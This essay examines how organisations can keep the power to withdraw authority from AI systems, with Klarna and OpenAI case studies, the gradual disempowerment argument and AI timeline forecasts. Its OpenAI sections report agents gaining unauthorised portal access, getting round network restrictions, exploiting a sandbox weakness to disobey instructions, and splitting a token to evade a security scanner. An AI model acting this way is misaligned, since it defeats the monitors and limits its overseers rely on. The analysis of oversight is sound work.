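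Then a fault starts costing the retailer £30,000 a week, and the vendor needs four weeks to fix it. Leaving the software on would cost £120,000 and switching it off would cost £89,600, so the manager switches it off.

Two years later, most of those people have left. Recruiting and training replacements would add £60,000, which brings the cost of switching off to £149,600. The manager still has the formal authority to stop the software, but if the same fault appears, she will leave it running, and on these figures that will be the better choice.

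The true cost is probably higher, because the remaining clerks are out of practice and other departments now depend on the software. For example, the warehouse may use the software's output to plan its inspections. Rivals that keep their own systems running can also offer faster refunds during the stoppage.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes lock-in, in which sunk costs, routines and the need to fit in with others make a choice hard to reverse, even if it was not the best one. For example, Britain chose between competing railway gauges by an Act of Parliament in 1846, and changing a gauge becomes very expensive once a whole network uses it.

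### Four conditions for withdrawal

An organisation can withdraw authority from an AI system in practice only if it has a trigger for doing so, a person empowered to act and a tested fallback, and can bear the consequences.

A trigger is a measurement, chosen in advance, that starts the process. The refund desk might use an error rate above 8 per cent in its weekly sample. Choosing the figure beforehand makes it harder for a busy manager to explain away a bad week. Without good monitoring, the process may start far too late. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian health-services portal on 18 June 2026, and that OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, 54 days later.

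An alarm also has to reach someone who can stop the system. On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got round network restrictions during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. According to Mediafax, the monitoring system detected this after about 15 minutes and a human reviewer began work three minutes later, but the run stopped only after about two and a half hours. OpenAI then revised its procedures for intervening. A retailer could avoid such a delay by letting any shift supervisor halt payments without asking, though restarting them would require a director's approval.

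A simple program could serve as the fallback instead of 40 clerks. It would pay small claims when a courier's scan matches the order and hold all others. Somebody has to test the fallback, because a plan written two years ago may rely on a database that no longer exists or on a colleague who has left.

Taking back only part of the software's authority can make withdrawal bearable. The retailer could restrict the software to claims under £20, or have it draft decisions for clerks to approve. The two best-documented recent withdrawals were both partial.

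### Klarna's return to human customer service

The Swedish payments company Klarna launched an AI assistant that it said could do the work of 700 full-time customer-service agents (Fisher, 2025, *Klarna Grapples with AI-Led Customer Service*). It also stopped hiring for more than a year (PYMNTS, *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*), and for months it boasted that AI had let it cut its workforce by over a thousand people (Fortune, 2025).

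In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company was recruiting people again. He said that it had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. He wanted customers to know that they could always reach a human.

Klarna could change course quickly because it had never gone as far as its publicity suggested. heise online's *After AI offensive* reports that several thousand human agents had worked in customer service throughout. Klarna's recruitment also began with a small pilot, in which staff logged in remotely to take work. The company hoped this arrangement would eventually replace the agents it hired through outside firms, so part of the recruitment was a change in how it employed people rather than a retreat from AI.

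The reversal was also limited in other ways. Siemiatkowski clarified his remarks within two weeks, and in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, March (2025) presents the change as a refinement of the AI strategy. Maginative's *Klarna Dials Back its AI Customer Service Strategy* reports that the company still expected its workforce to shrink as people left. According to ITPro, Siemiatkowski said at an event in London that human service was "always going to be a VIP thing". Most of the evidence is his own statements, which do not show how far quality fell or whether it recovered.

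### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had let some staff use it under monitoring. In one test, they told the model to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and made the submission. In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using an access token. The model split the token into two pieces and rejoined them later, so that the scanner never processed the whole token.

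OpenAI paused access to the model. It built new tests from these incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions. Because each step may look harmless on its own, it also added a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

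That judgement is questionable. In one of the "low-severity" cases, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on a shared computing system, but the command timed out. Replays also do not reproduce a model's behaviour exactly. Several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI said it had seen no serious attempt to get round the safeguards.

The two companies met the four conditions in different ways:

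| Condition | Klarna | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The chief executive's view that quality had fallen | Particular unwanted actions that monitoring revealed |
| Person empowered to act | The chief executive | OpenAI's own staff, who controlled the model and all access to it |
| Fallback | Several thousand human agents already at work | Presumably earlier models and ordinary research methods |
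| Cost | Extra spending on people, starting with a small pilot | Delays to internal work, with no outside customers affected |

Both withdrew before becoming fully dependent on the system. Neither case shows that a company could take work back after its last experienced employee had left.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that whole societies could lose control in much the same way as the refund manager. No AI system would have to seize power. The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

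1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve human interests reasonably well.
2. They do so partly because people direct them, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot function without people's work and cooperation.
3. As AI systems become better or cheaper than people at more tasks, organisations will replace people, and each replacement will look sensible by itself.
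4. Where an institution already rewards outcomes that people do not want, AI systems may pursue those outcomes more effectively than people did.
5. A loss of influence in one area weakens people elsewhere, since economic power affects politics and both affect culture.
6. People could therefore lose their influence over all of these systems, permanently.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. A government funded by income tax needs people who are healthy and educated enough to earn. It also needs soldiers who will follow orders and officials who will carry out policies, and either group can refuse. If most of its revenue came from a few AI companies, and machines did the policing and paperwork, it could ignore its citizens with fewer consequences. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which get their income from resources such as oil and depend less on taxpayers.

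*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how this might happen inside government. Visible crises draw money and staff away from slow-moving problems. AI systems can respond to the crises faster than people, so human deliberation begins to look too slow, and institutions cut it. The people who remain get less practice at making difficult decisions, so further cuts seem reasonable.

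A benefits agency might have a unit of 12 lawyers who check whether its software still follows the law. If the agency moves two of them to answering letters each time complaints surge, and does not move them back, nobody will be left to check the software after six surges, even though no one decided to close the unit.

Sahoo simulates this process and finds that within 15 to 20 years, human capacity falls too low to recover. Safeguards such as appeals delay that point to between 25 and 35 years. These figures come from the model's assumptions, not from data on real institutions.

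Robodebt partly supports the account. Cutting the calls to employers seemed to save money until the Australian government had to pay compensation, so deliberation had been worth more than the government's financial records suggested. An institution that learned from this would keep some deliberation. But the compensation came years later, largely under a different government, which weakens the incentive to learn.

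### Objections and replies

Kulveit and colleagues argue that formal control may not be enough, even though voters can still replace a government and shareholders can replace a board. They cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital would not protect people either. If AI systems manage a company in ways its owners cannot follow, the owners are like the uninformed superior in Aghion and Tirole's model, who approves whatever her subordinate proposes. Formal control could become empty in this way, but owners who keep independent auditors and a workable alternative still have real authority.

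Institutions also check one another, as when a government regulates companies or a court overrules a government. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that these checks could weaken together, because the same technology reduces every institution's need for people. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose new checks and balances that treat some AI systems as a fourth societal actor, alongside people, the state and companies. They use this label to describe the power these systems exercise and do not claim that the systems are persons. The label could still help a company blame its software, which is the "ethics sink" that Schmitz and Bryson warn about.

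A more hopeful objection is that AI systems that reliably do what people want could increase human influence. A tenant's AI system might read a 400-page planning proposal and explain how to oppose it. Kulveit and colleagues partly agree, and suggest developing AI delegates that could represent people's interests at the speed of other AI systems. But a delegate helps the tenant only if the planning office has some reason to listen. Reliable AI could also speed up the process Kulveit and colleagues fear, since refund software that does exactly what the retailer wants removes the retailer's need for clerks.

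Competition may also favour institutions that stay accountable. Klarna brought back human staff because it thought customers valued them, and a bank that can explain its decisions may attract more business. This works where customers can see the difference and switch, so it gives little protection to someone dealing with a tax office. Siemiatkowski's "VIP" remark also suggests that companies may sell human attention mainly to those who pay more.

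Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat people as passive. He says they describe feedback that worsens people's loss of influence but neglect feedback that would slow it. Workers have often resisted new machines, from the Luddites who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812 to the American screenwriters who struck in 2023 and demanded limits on AI. Countries also differ in how they regulate AI and protect workers, so he thinks a single worldwide decline in human influence is unlikely. He also thinks fear of advanced AI could cause social upheaval before the technology arrives.

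Resistance is likely, but its success is less certain. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. He also expects people whose jobs depend on AI companies to defend those companies, and his own account of lock-in explains why a late protest might fail. His objection is strongest against the claim that disempowerment would be global and permanent.

The steps of the argument differ greatly in how much evidence supports them:

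| Step | Evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | Some oil-rich states depend little on taxpayers and are less accountable to them | Plausible, but the size of the effect is disputed, and Norway stayed democratic after finding oil |
| Organisations replace people when AI is cheaper | Klarna's cuts, and weaker hiring of young workers in exposed occupations | Supported for some tasks, though the hiring data do not prove that AI was the cause |
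| Capacity fades after delegation | Studies of doctors and programmers | Some support for individuals, little for whole institutions |
| Losses spread from one area to another | Wealth has often bought political influence | Conjecture where AI is the cause |
| The loss becomes permanent | No case so far, and both Klarna and OpenAI partly reversed course | Conjecture |

Kulveit and colleagues presented the argument at a machine-learning conference in 2025 as a position paper, a format meant more for arguments than for new findings. The paper gives good reasons to watch how dependent an institution is becoming on AI, but it does not establish how likely the final outcome is.

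### Expiry dates, drills, suppliers and reserved decisions

Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI as stopgaps, since a country or company that accepts them may fall behind one that does not. A stopgap can still be valuable if it lets people withdraw authority from AI while they learn more. There is little evidence on how well the usual safeguards work for AI, so the case for them rests mainly on experience with older technologies and on reasoning.

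An expiry date makes a delegated power lapse unless somebody renews it. The people who want to keep the software then have to argue for it, rather than the people who want to stop it having to argue against it. But renewal can become routine. In 2001, the US Congress put an expiry date on the Patriot Act's power to demand business records, then renewed the power several times before letting it lapse in 2020. The refund manager who can no longer run the desk by hand would also renew, whatever she thought of the software. Renewal should therefore require current evidence, such as the error rate and proof that the fallback works.

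A drill provides that proof. Suppose the retailer switches the software off for one day, when 2,000 claims arrive. Its ten clerks settle 40 each, which leaves 1,600 waiting. The retailer learns that its staff can cover only a fifth of the work and that it needs a simpler program for the rest. Netflix goes further with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down the company's servers at random so that engineers build services that survive a failure. The retailer should vary the timing and length of its drills, because one quiet day cannot show whether the refund desk would last a month in December.

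A second supplier protects the retailer if the first raises prices, withdraws a model or changes it badly, but only if the retailer has already sent the second supplier real claims and checked the results. If both suppliers rent the same underlying model, one fault could disable both. Switching AI suppliers also leaves the retailer just as dependent on AI. Financial firms in the European Union already face a stricter duty under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. They must have tested exit plans for outside technology services that support critical functions.

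Organisations can also reserve some decisions for people. Sahoo would require human deliberation on high-impact choices, partly because people lose the ability to deliberate if they never do it, and would give long-term institutions budgets that cannot be diverted to crises. Sahoo accepts that this would waste money. A protected budget could also keep a useless department running. A narrower rule would cost less. It would reserve only the decisions that affect whether authority can be withdrawn, such as changing the trigger, renewing the delegation or cutting the money for drills. If the software recommended closing its own fallback to save money, and a busy manager approved, the organisation would soon lose its other safeguards too.

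Of these four safeguards, drills deserve priority because they show whether the second supplier works and whether a manager could really refuse to renew, which nobody can learn from reading a policy.

### Should AI help design the rules that govern it?

AI systems can also write triggers, expiry rules and laws. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, thinks everyone working on AI governance probably already uses chatbots for research and editing. He expects that, if progress continues, institutions designed by AI will someday outperform those designed by people. He looks to American administrative law for limits on this delegation, because Congress already delegates power to agencies that know more than it does and may not share its aims.

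| Rule for agencies | Possible rule for AI |
|---|---|
| Congress must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide them | People set the aim before an AI system drafts the details |
| On major questions, Congress must delegate explicitly | People design the gravest rules, such as those on military use of autonomous AI, or closely supervise their design |
| Agencies must give their true reasons and consider all the evidence | The AI system gives reasons that people can check |
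| The public can comment on proposed rules | The AI system must take comments into account and answer them |

For example, an AI system might propose when a developer should have to run a full safety evaluation of a new model. People would first tell it which risks matter, and an accountable person would then accept or reject its proposal. Caputo calls his analysis preliminary and does not offer it as a complete set of rules.

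The comparison is useful for procedure but weaker on independence. Congress can question an agency's staff, hire experts who disagree with them, or abolish the agency. Those powers would be less effective if Congress's experts relied on the same AI model that drafted the rules. The person who accepts or rejects a proposal also faces the usual limits of human review.

Caputo hopes that people will be able to see an AI system's reasons for acting more clearly than they can see a human agency's. OpenAI's long-running model gives this hope some support, because it wrote in its reasoning and comments to the user that it was trying to get round the scanner. But written reasoning is not always reliable, and the same incident shows that a model can learn what an approval system fails to detect. Such a model could be very useful for finding loopholes in a draft rule, but it should not have the final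 say on whether to close them.

A government could let AI systems draft rules and look for flaws in each other's drafts, provided people who did not build those systems decide what to adopt. It would also need officials who understand the previous rules well enough to restore them if the new ones fail.

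## How far the case for redesign depends on AI forecasts

Drills, second suppliers and protected budgets cost money now and bring benefits later, if at all. How much an organisation should spend on them this year depends partly on when AI systems will be able to do far more than they can today. Forecasters disagree by more than 20 years about when that will happen.

### Three dates that forecasts merge

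A forecast about AI and work can be about when a system will be able to do the work, when organisations will use it, or when they will have reorganised around it. Suppose that by 2027 software can settle a retailer's refund disputes over torn jackets as well as an experienced clerk. The retailer starts using it in 2029, when its contract with another vendor ends. By 2032 the retailer has rewritten its job descriptions, set up appeals and trained people to check refusals. A forecast that AI would replace refund clerks by 2027 would have been right only about what the software could do.

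The retailer is most exposed between 2029 and 2032, when software makes the decisions but the checks are still designed for clerks. It can shorten that period by starting its reforms sooner or by delaying the software. Much depends on lead time, the time an institution needs to design, adopt and learn to work under new rules. Lead times can be long. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's oversight duties for uses such as hiring will apply from December 2027, more than six and a half years later.

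### The newest forecasts

The earliest dates come from the *AI 2027* group, whose widely read scenario describes very fast AI progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that an AI company would rather rely on it and dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without any AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development substantially.

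These forecasts have moved quickly. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's director, had moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. But in August he gave only a 50 per cent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

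Lifland and colleagues attribute the latest change mainly to METR's report on Anthropic. METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80 per cent of the company's acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4 per cent. When they kept only the runs of their model that matched METR's estimate, the median date was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. These methods rely heavily on evidence from Anthropic, most of which the company redacted, so their results are less independent than they appear.

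METR thought the true pace could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier one, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. It ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation. But economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, as Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The blogger TheZvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent and worries that some people are overreacting. Most people who fear an AI takeover still expect the extreme risks to be a few years away rather than a few months, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

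A simpler model that the AI Futures Project published in August shows how much forecasts depend on numbers that nobody can measure well. In the model, AI makes programmers U times as fast, and U − 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that U was 2, that U − 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would need a U of 20. U − 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. He also mentioned 1.04 as something like a lower bound for U. Starting from that value, it would take 44 months and arrive in April 2030.

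Two other sets of forecasts give later dates, though both predate METR's report. One comes from Metaculus, a website where members of the public make forecasts. The other comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

| Source | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI replaces all human researchers at an AI company | Probably in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
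| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI passes a set of tests, including a conversation test and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A general AI system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April to May 2026 | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if it happens before 2100 |

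The forecast in the last row is conditional on such AI arriving before 2100. The panel's median estimate of that chance was 80 per cent, so its forecasts imply roughly a 40 per cent chance of such AI by 2050.

The difference in milestones explains only part of the gap. If AI replaced every researcher at an AI company in 2027, it would probably help automate other office work long before 2050. The underlying disagreement is about whether automated research would quickly improve AI at everything, or whether slow experiments, scarce data and tasks that are hard to check would hold it back.

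Forecasters' recent track records somewhat favour the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters had underestimated it most and AI experts less, while leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Events those leaders expected within six months typically took between six and 18 months. If that ratio held over longer periods, which is a guess, OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 would be met between then and late 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute itself says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

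### What METR's time horizon measures

Many of these forecasts draw on METR's "time horizon". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that an AI model completes with 50 per cent success. According to Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, researchers time human experts on tasks that last from seconds to many hours, estimate how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer, and find the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent.

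METR fits a curve that can be written as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

where t is the time a human needs, h is the model's horizon and β is how steeply its success falls. A 12-hour horizon does not mean that the model can work unsupervised for 12 hours. If β is 1, a model with that horizon succeeds 80 per cent of the time on three-hour tasks, and 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of about seven minutes. A refund desk that needs 99 per cent accuracy should pay more attention to the seven minutes, although a curve fitted mostly to harder tasks is a rough guide to such high reliability.

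Recent estimates of AI time horizons are very uncertain. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long humans would need for them. METR's estimate of the time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that interval covers more than 14 months of progress. METR warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

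Multiplying task length by the same factor also does not always increase difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each multiple, so the finding gives more reason to doubt the speed of past progress than the newest trend.

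On 20 November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new tests include much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

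This fits Epoch AI's earlier finding that measured progress has accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It suggests that software at the refund desk will become reliable at handling payments well before it is reliable at settling disputes over torn jackets, and that a single forecast date for "AI" is of little use in deciding which reforms to start.

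Naam makes a stronger objection, based on how AI performs inside AI companies. Using figures released by OpenAI and Google, he calculates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on real tasks lasting about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The 16-minute figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Benchmark-based estimates of the task length were 33 times as high as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as high as the Google one.

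Part of that gap arises because METR's human times came from generally skilled people, and an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times as fast. If experts were ten times as fast, the gap with OpenAI would shrink from a factor of 33 to about three, or less than two doublings. Naam's evidence on growth therefore matters more than his evidence on level. He finds that OpenAI's real-world figure rose much more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends predicted. Four months is a short period, but if the pattern lasts, forecasts based on benchmarks will be years too early for ordinary work.

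### From use to reorganisation

Firms' use of AI is growing more slowly than AI's measured abilities. In a regular US Census Bureau survey, the share of firms that said they used AI in any part of their business rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). At that rate, half of American firms would use AI in a little under five years. The survey counts a shop that writes one advertisement with a chatbot the same as a company that runs its refund desk with agents, so it cannot show when firms reorganise.

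In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. The survey is consistent with the benefits coming only after firms reorganise, and also with many of the agents not being worth much.

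*The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economist Paul David, gives a historical reason to expect a delay. The first central power stations in London and New York opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share passed half only around 1920, and the large productivity gains came over the next decade.

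Many factories first replaced their steam engine with one big electric motor. It turned the same overhead shafts and belts, so machines still had to stand close to the shafts, and the whole system had to run even when only one machine was needed. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Factories could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Owners delayed because their old buildings still worked and were expensive to replace. David attributed about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s to the spread of these motors.

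A retailer that adds an AI drafting tool to an unchanged refund desk resembles a factory that replaced its steam engine with one big electric motor but kept its layout. It will probably gain more if it also changes inspections, approvals and the division of work. Studies of software development show a similar pattern, in which programmers wrote far more code after adopting AI but released only slightly more software.

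But there are good reasons to expect a shorter delay than 40 years. Offices can use AI on computers and networks they already own, and few firms have to replace a building to do so. AI can also help with the reorganisation itself, which electric motors could not do. A coding agent, for example, can connect an old stock system to a new one. Models also improve every few months, which could speed up reorganisation, or delay it if managers wait for the next version before rebuilding their procedures.

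Other delays depend on people. A coding agent cannot shorten a five-year apprenticeship, a notice period in a contract or the time a parliament needs to change the law. Office work could therefore reorganise in years rather than decades, with regulated and public work taking longer. Researchers could test this by comparing firms that redesigned their procedures with similar firms that only added agents. If David's account applies to AI, the firms that redesigned should gain much more.

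The comparison with factories leaves out a safety risk. A factory that was slow to rearrange its machines lost output, but its new motor made no decisions. If a benefits agency hands decisions to software before rearranging its checks, the software may bill the wrong people. Slow reorganisation is therefore reassuring only if organisations are equally slow to hand over authority.

### Four positions on when to act

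Some people think short timelines make redesign urgent. Their best argument is that an institution that needs three years to change its rules cannot wait for proof that capable AI will arrive in two. By the time AI can plainly do the work, competitors will be using it, leaving little time to design checks. The usual reply is that the forecasts are too unstable to plan around. Kokotajlo's dates moved by more than a year within eight months, and rules written in a hurry may fit the wrong technology. These objections justify choosing reforms that would be useful under several forecasts rather than waiting for forecasters to agree.

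Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect institutions to have time to adapt. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes progress in AI methods from the products that firms build with them and from the use of those products. They argue that use spreads only as fast as people and organisations can change, and more slowly still where mistakes are dangerous. In 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but this use took up between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think institutions can learn from problems as they occur, which should lead to better rules than relying on guesses about future systems.

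Their evidence on AI use is from 2024, and agents have spread since, but the 2026 surveys still mostly support their argument. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised by models' weakness on open-ended tasks in METR's November update, according to Newsroom America. The argument's main weakness is that an average can hide a few organisations that move very fast. An AI company can use a new model internally as soon as it has trained it, as OpenAI did before its agents broke into Hugging Face. One government department can automate decisions about hundreds of thousands of people, as happened with Robodebt, while most offices change nothing. Adapting as problems occur works only if people notice the problems early and can reverse them.

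A third view is that much of the redesign is worth doing no matter when powerful AI arrives. Robodebt caused harm using only simple arithmetic, so a rule that someone must check whether automated debts are lawful would have been useful without any advance in AI. So would naming an owner for each kind of decision, or keeping records that let people explain a refusal. TheZvi makes the related point that a plan is bad if it fails either when powerful AI arrives in 2027 or when powerful AI takes longer.

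This is the most persuasive view for inexpensive reforms, but people can use it to justify almost anything they already wanted. The timing of AI progress still matters for costly reforms. A ministry that builds a large new regulator for AI agents has less money for hospitals, and if the agents arrive 20 years later, it has spent that money too early.

The last position is that very capable AI will make today's redesign obsolete. Most institutional problems come from people's limited time, knowledge and ability to reach agreement, and a much more intelligent system might solve them better than any committee can now. If so, the difficult period will be short, and people should work on making AI systems safe rather than on redesigning institutions.

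The argument is reasonable for detailed procedures, which may not outlast the next few models. But it assumes that the new systems will do what people want and that someone can tell whether they do. Existing institutions will make that judgement and decide how much authority to hand over. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) also argues that people cannot always leave such problems to future AI systems, because some may arrive before the systems that could help, and decisions made in the meantime may be hard to reverse. An inexpensive reform also doesn't have to last long to be worthwhile. If better records cost the retailer £10,000 to set up and save £20,000 a year, they pay for themselves in six months.

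### A rule for acting early

A simple rule can turn these positions into a decision. Let p be the chance that AI arrives before a later start could finish, D the loss from being unready, and C the extra cost of acting early instead of later. Acting now is worthwhile if

p·D > C

C includes the risk of designing for the wrong technology, and any immediate benefit of the reform reduces C. People with short timelines think p is high, while Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies that p is low for most organisations. People who would act whatever the date think C is close to zero or negative. Those who expect AI to make the redesign obsolete in effect believe that an early reform would prevent little of D.

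Suppose D is 10 units. A measure with a C of 1 is then justified if p is above 10 per cent, and one with a C of 5 only if p is above 50 per cent. The table compares a forecaster whose p is 60 per cent with one whose p is 15 per cent. The costs are invented.

| Reform | C | Start now if p exceeds | Forecaster at 60% | Forecaster at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an owner for each kind of decision and keep usable records | 0.5 | 5% | Start | Start |
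| Run switch-off drills and check a sample of decisions | 1 | 10% | Start | Start |
| Pay for extra trainee posts | 3 | 30% | Start | Wait |
| Reorganise every department around agents | 5 | 50% | Start | Wait |
| Create a new regulator with its own inspectors | 8 | 80% | Wait | Wait |

The two forecasters disagree by a factor of four, but both would start the same two reforms now, so an organisation can begin those before deciding which forecaster to believe. It needs better forecasts mainly for reforms with moderate costs, such as the trainee posts. If it delays a reform, it also has to make sure it can still start later. A firm that lets its last experienced clerks leave may find that starting later costs far more than it expected.

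Each threshold in the table is correct only if the reform would prevent the whole loss of 10 units. If drills prevented only 2 units of it, the threshold for starting them would rise from 10 to 50 per cent. An organisation should therefore estimate D separately for each reform.

The rule also assumes that an early start would finish in time, which may not hold if timelines are very short. Suppose that reorganising every department takes two years. An organisation that starts in November 2026 finishes in November 2028, and one that waits two years finishes in November 2030. The forecaster at 60 per cent might put the chance that AI arrives before November 2028 at 45 per cent, and the chance that it arrives in the following two years at 15 per cent. Starting now changes whether the organisation is ready only if AI arrives in those two later years. Her effective p is therefore 15 per cent, and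 the benefit of 1.5 no longer covers the cost of 5, unless a half-finished reorganisation would also help.

Someone who expects AI very soon should therefore start with quick measures. The retailer can make someone responsible for small refunds this week and run a drill next month. Longer projects make most sense for people who expect AI late enough to finish the project first, but too soon to delay starting it.

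Finally, p has to refer to the right arrival date. For a retailer, that is the date when its own suppliers, competitors or customers will be using much more capable agents, which may be years after an AI company has them. For the AI company, the two dates are almost the same, so Lifland and colleagues' forecast applies much more directly to its controls than to a retailer's.

### How institutions change the date

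Institutions affect the arrival date as well as predicting it. A rule requiring a licensed professional to sign a decision delays the use of AI even where the software is good enough. Good institutions can also speed up its use. A hospital may adopt a diagnostic system sooner if an independent body has tested it and an insurer will cover its mistakes. Certification could therefore speed up the use of AI even if its supporters want to slow it down.

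Institutions can also try to slow AI development. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on the industry to slow its work so that safety measures could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it. TheZvi's *AI #197* reports that Amodei later published a second essay with a five-part plan for legislation.

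Lifland and colleagues would prefer to go further, with an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They think companies are not on course to make a Superhuman AI Researcher pursue the goals people intend, and that China could probably steal the method for training one. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, has also called for a pause until safety and security are much better.

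A slowdown helps an institution only if the institution uses the extra time. Suppose a reform takes three years, there is a 60 per cent chance that AI arrives before it finishes, and the loss in that case is 10 units. The expected loss is then 6 units. If a slowdown delays AI by a year and cuts the chance to 45 per cent, the expected loss falls to 4.5 units. But if the institution responds by starting the reform a year later, the chance returns to 60 per cent and the expected loss to 6 units.

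It is also uncertain whether a voluntary slowdown would last. Each company has a reason to continue if it doubts its rivals will stop, so outsiders need a way to check whether companies are slowing down. ETV Bharat notes that METR was still investigating Anthropic's acceleration when Amodei made his call. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's. No law requires this access, so Anthropic can withdraw it.

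OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed it as a measure of progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, in this case before the company trains it further for particular kinds of work. Regulators could use it to compare companies' progress, but it would miss improvements from the later training, which has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics. A limit based on perplexity alone would therefore leave companies free to speed up in the areas where AI most helps with AI research.

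Lifland and colleagues' dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. If an agreement among governments or companies slowed AI development and 2027 passed without the predicted advances, that would not show that the forecasters had been wrong. It also would not show that preparation had been unnecessary, because the slowdown would have given institutions the extra time.
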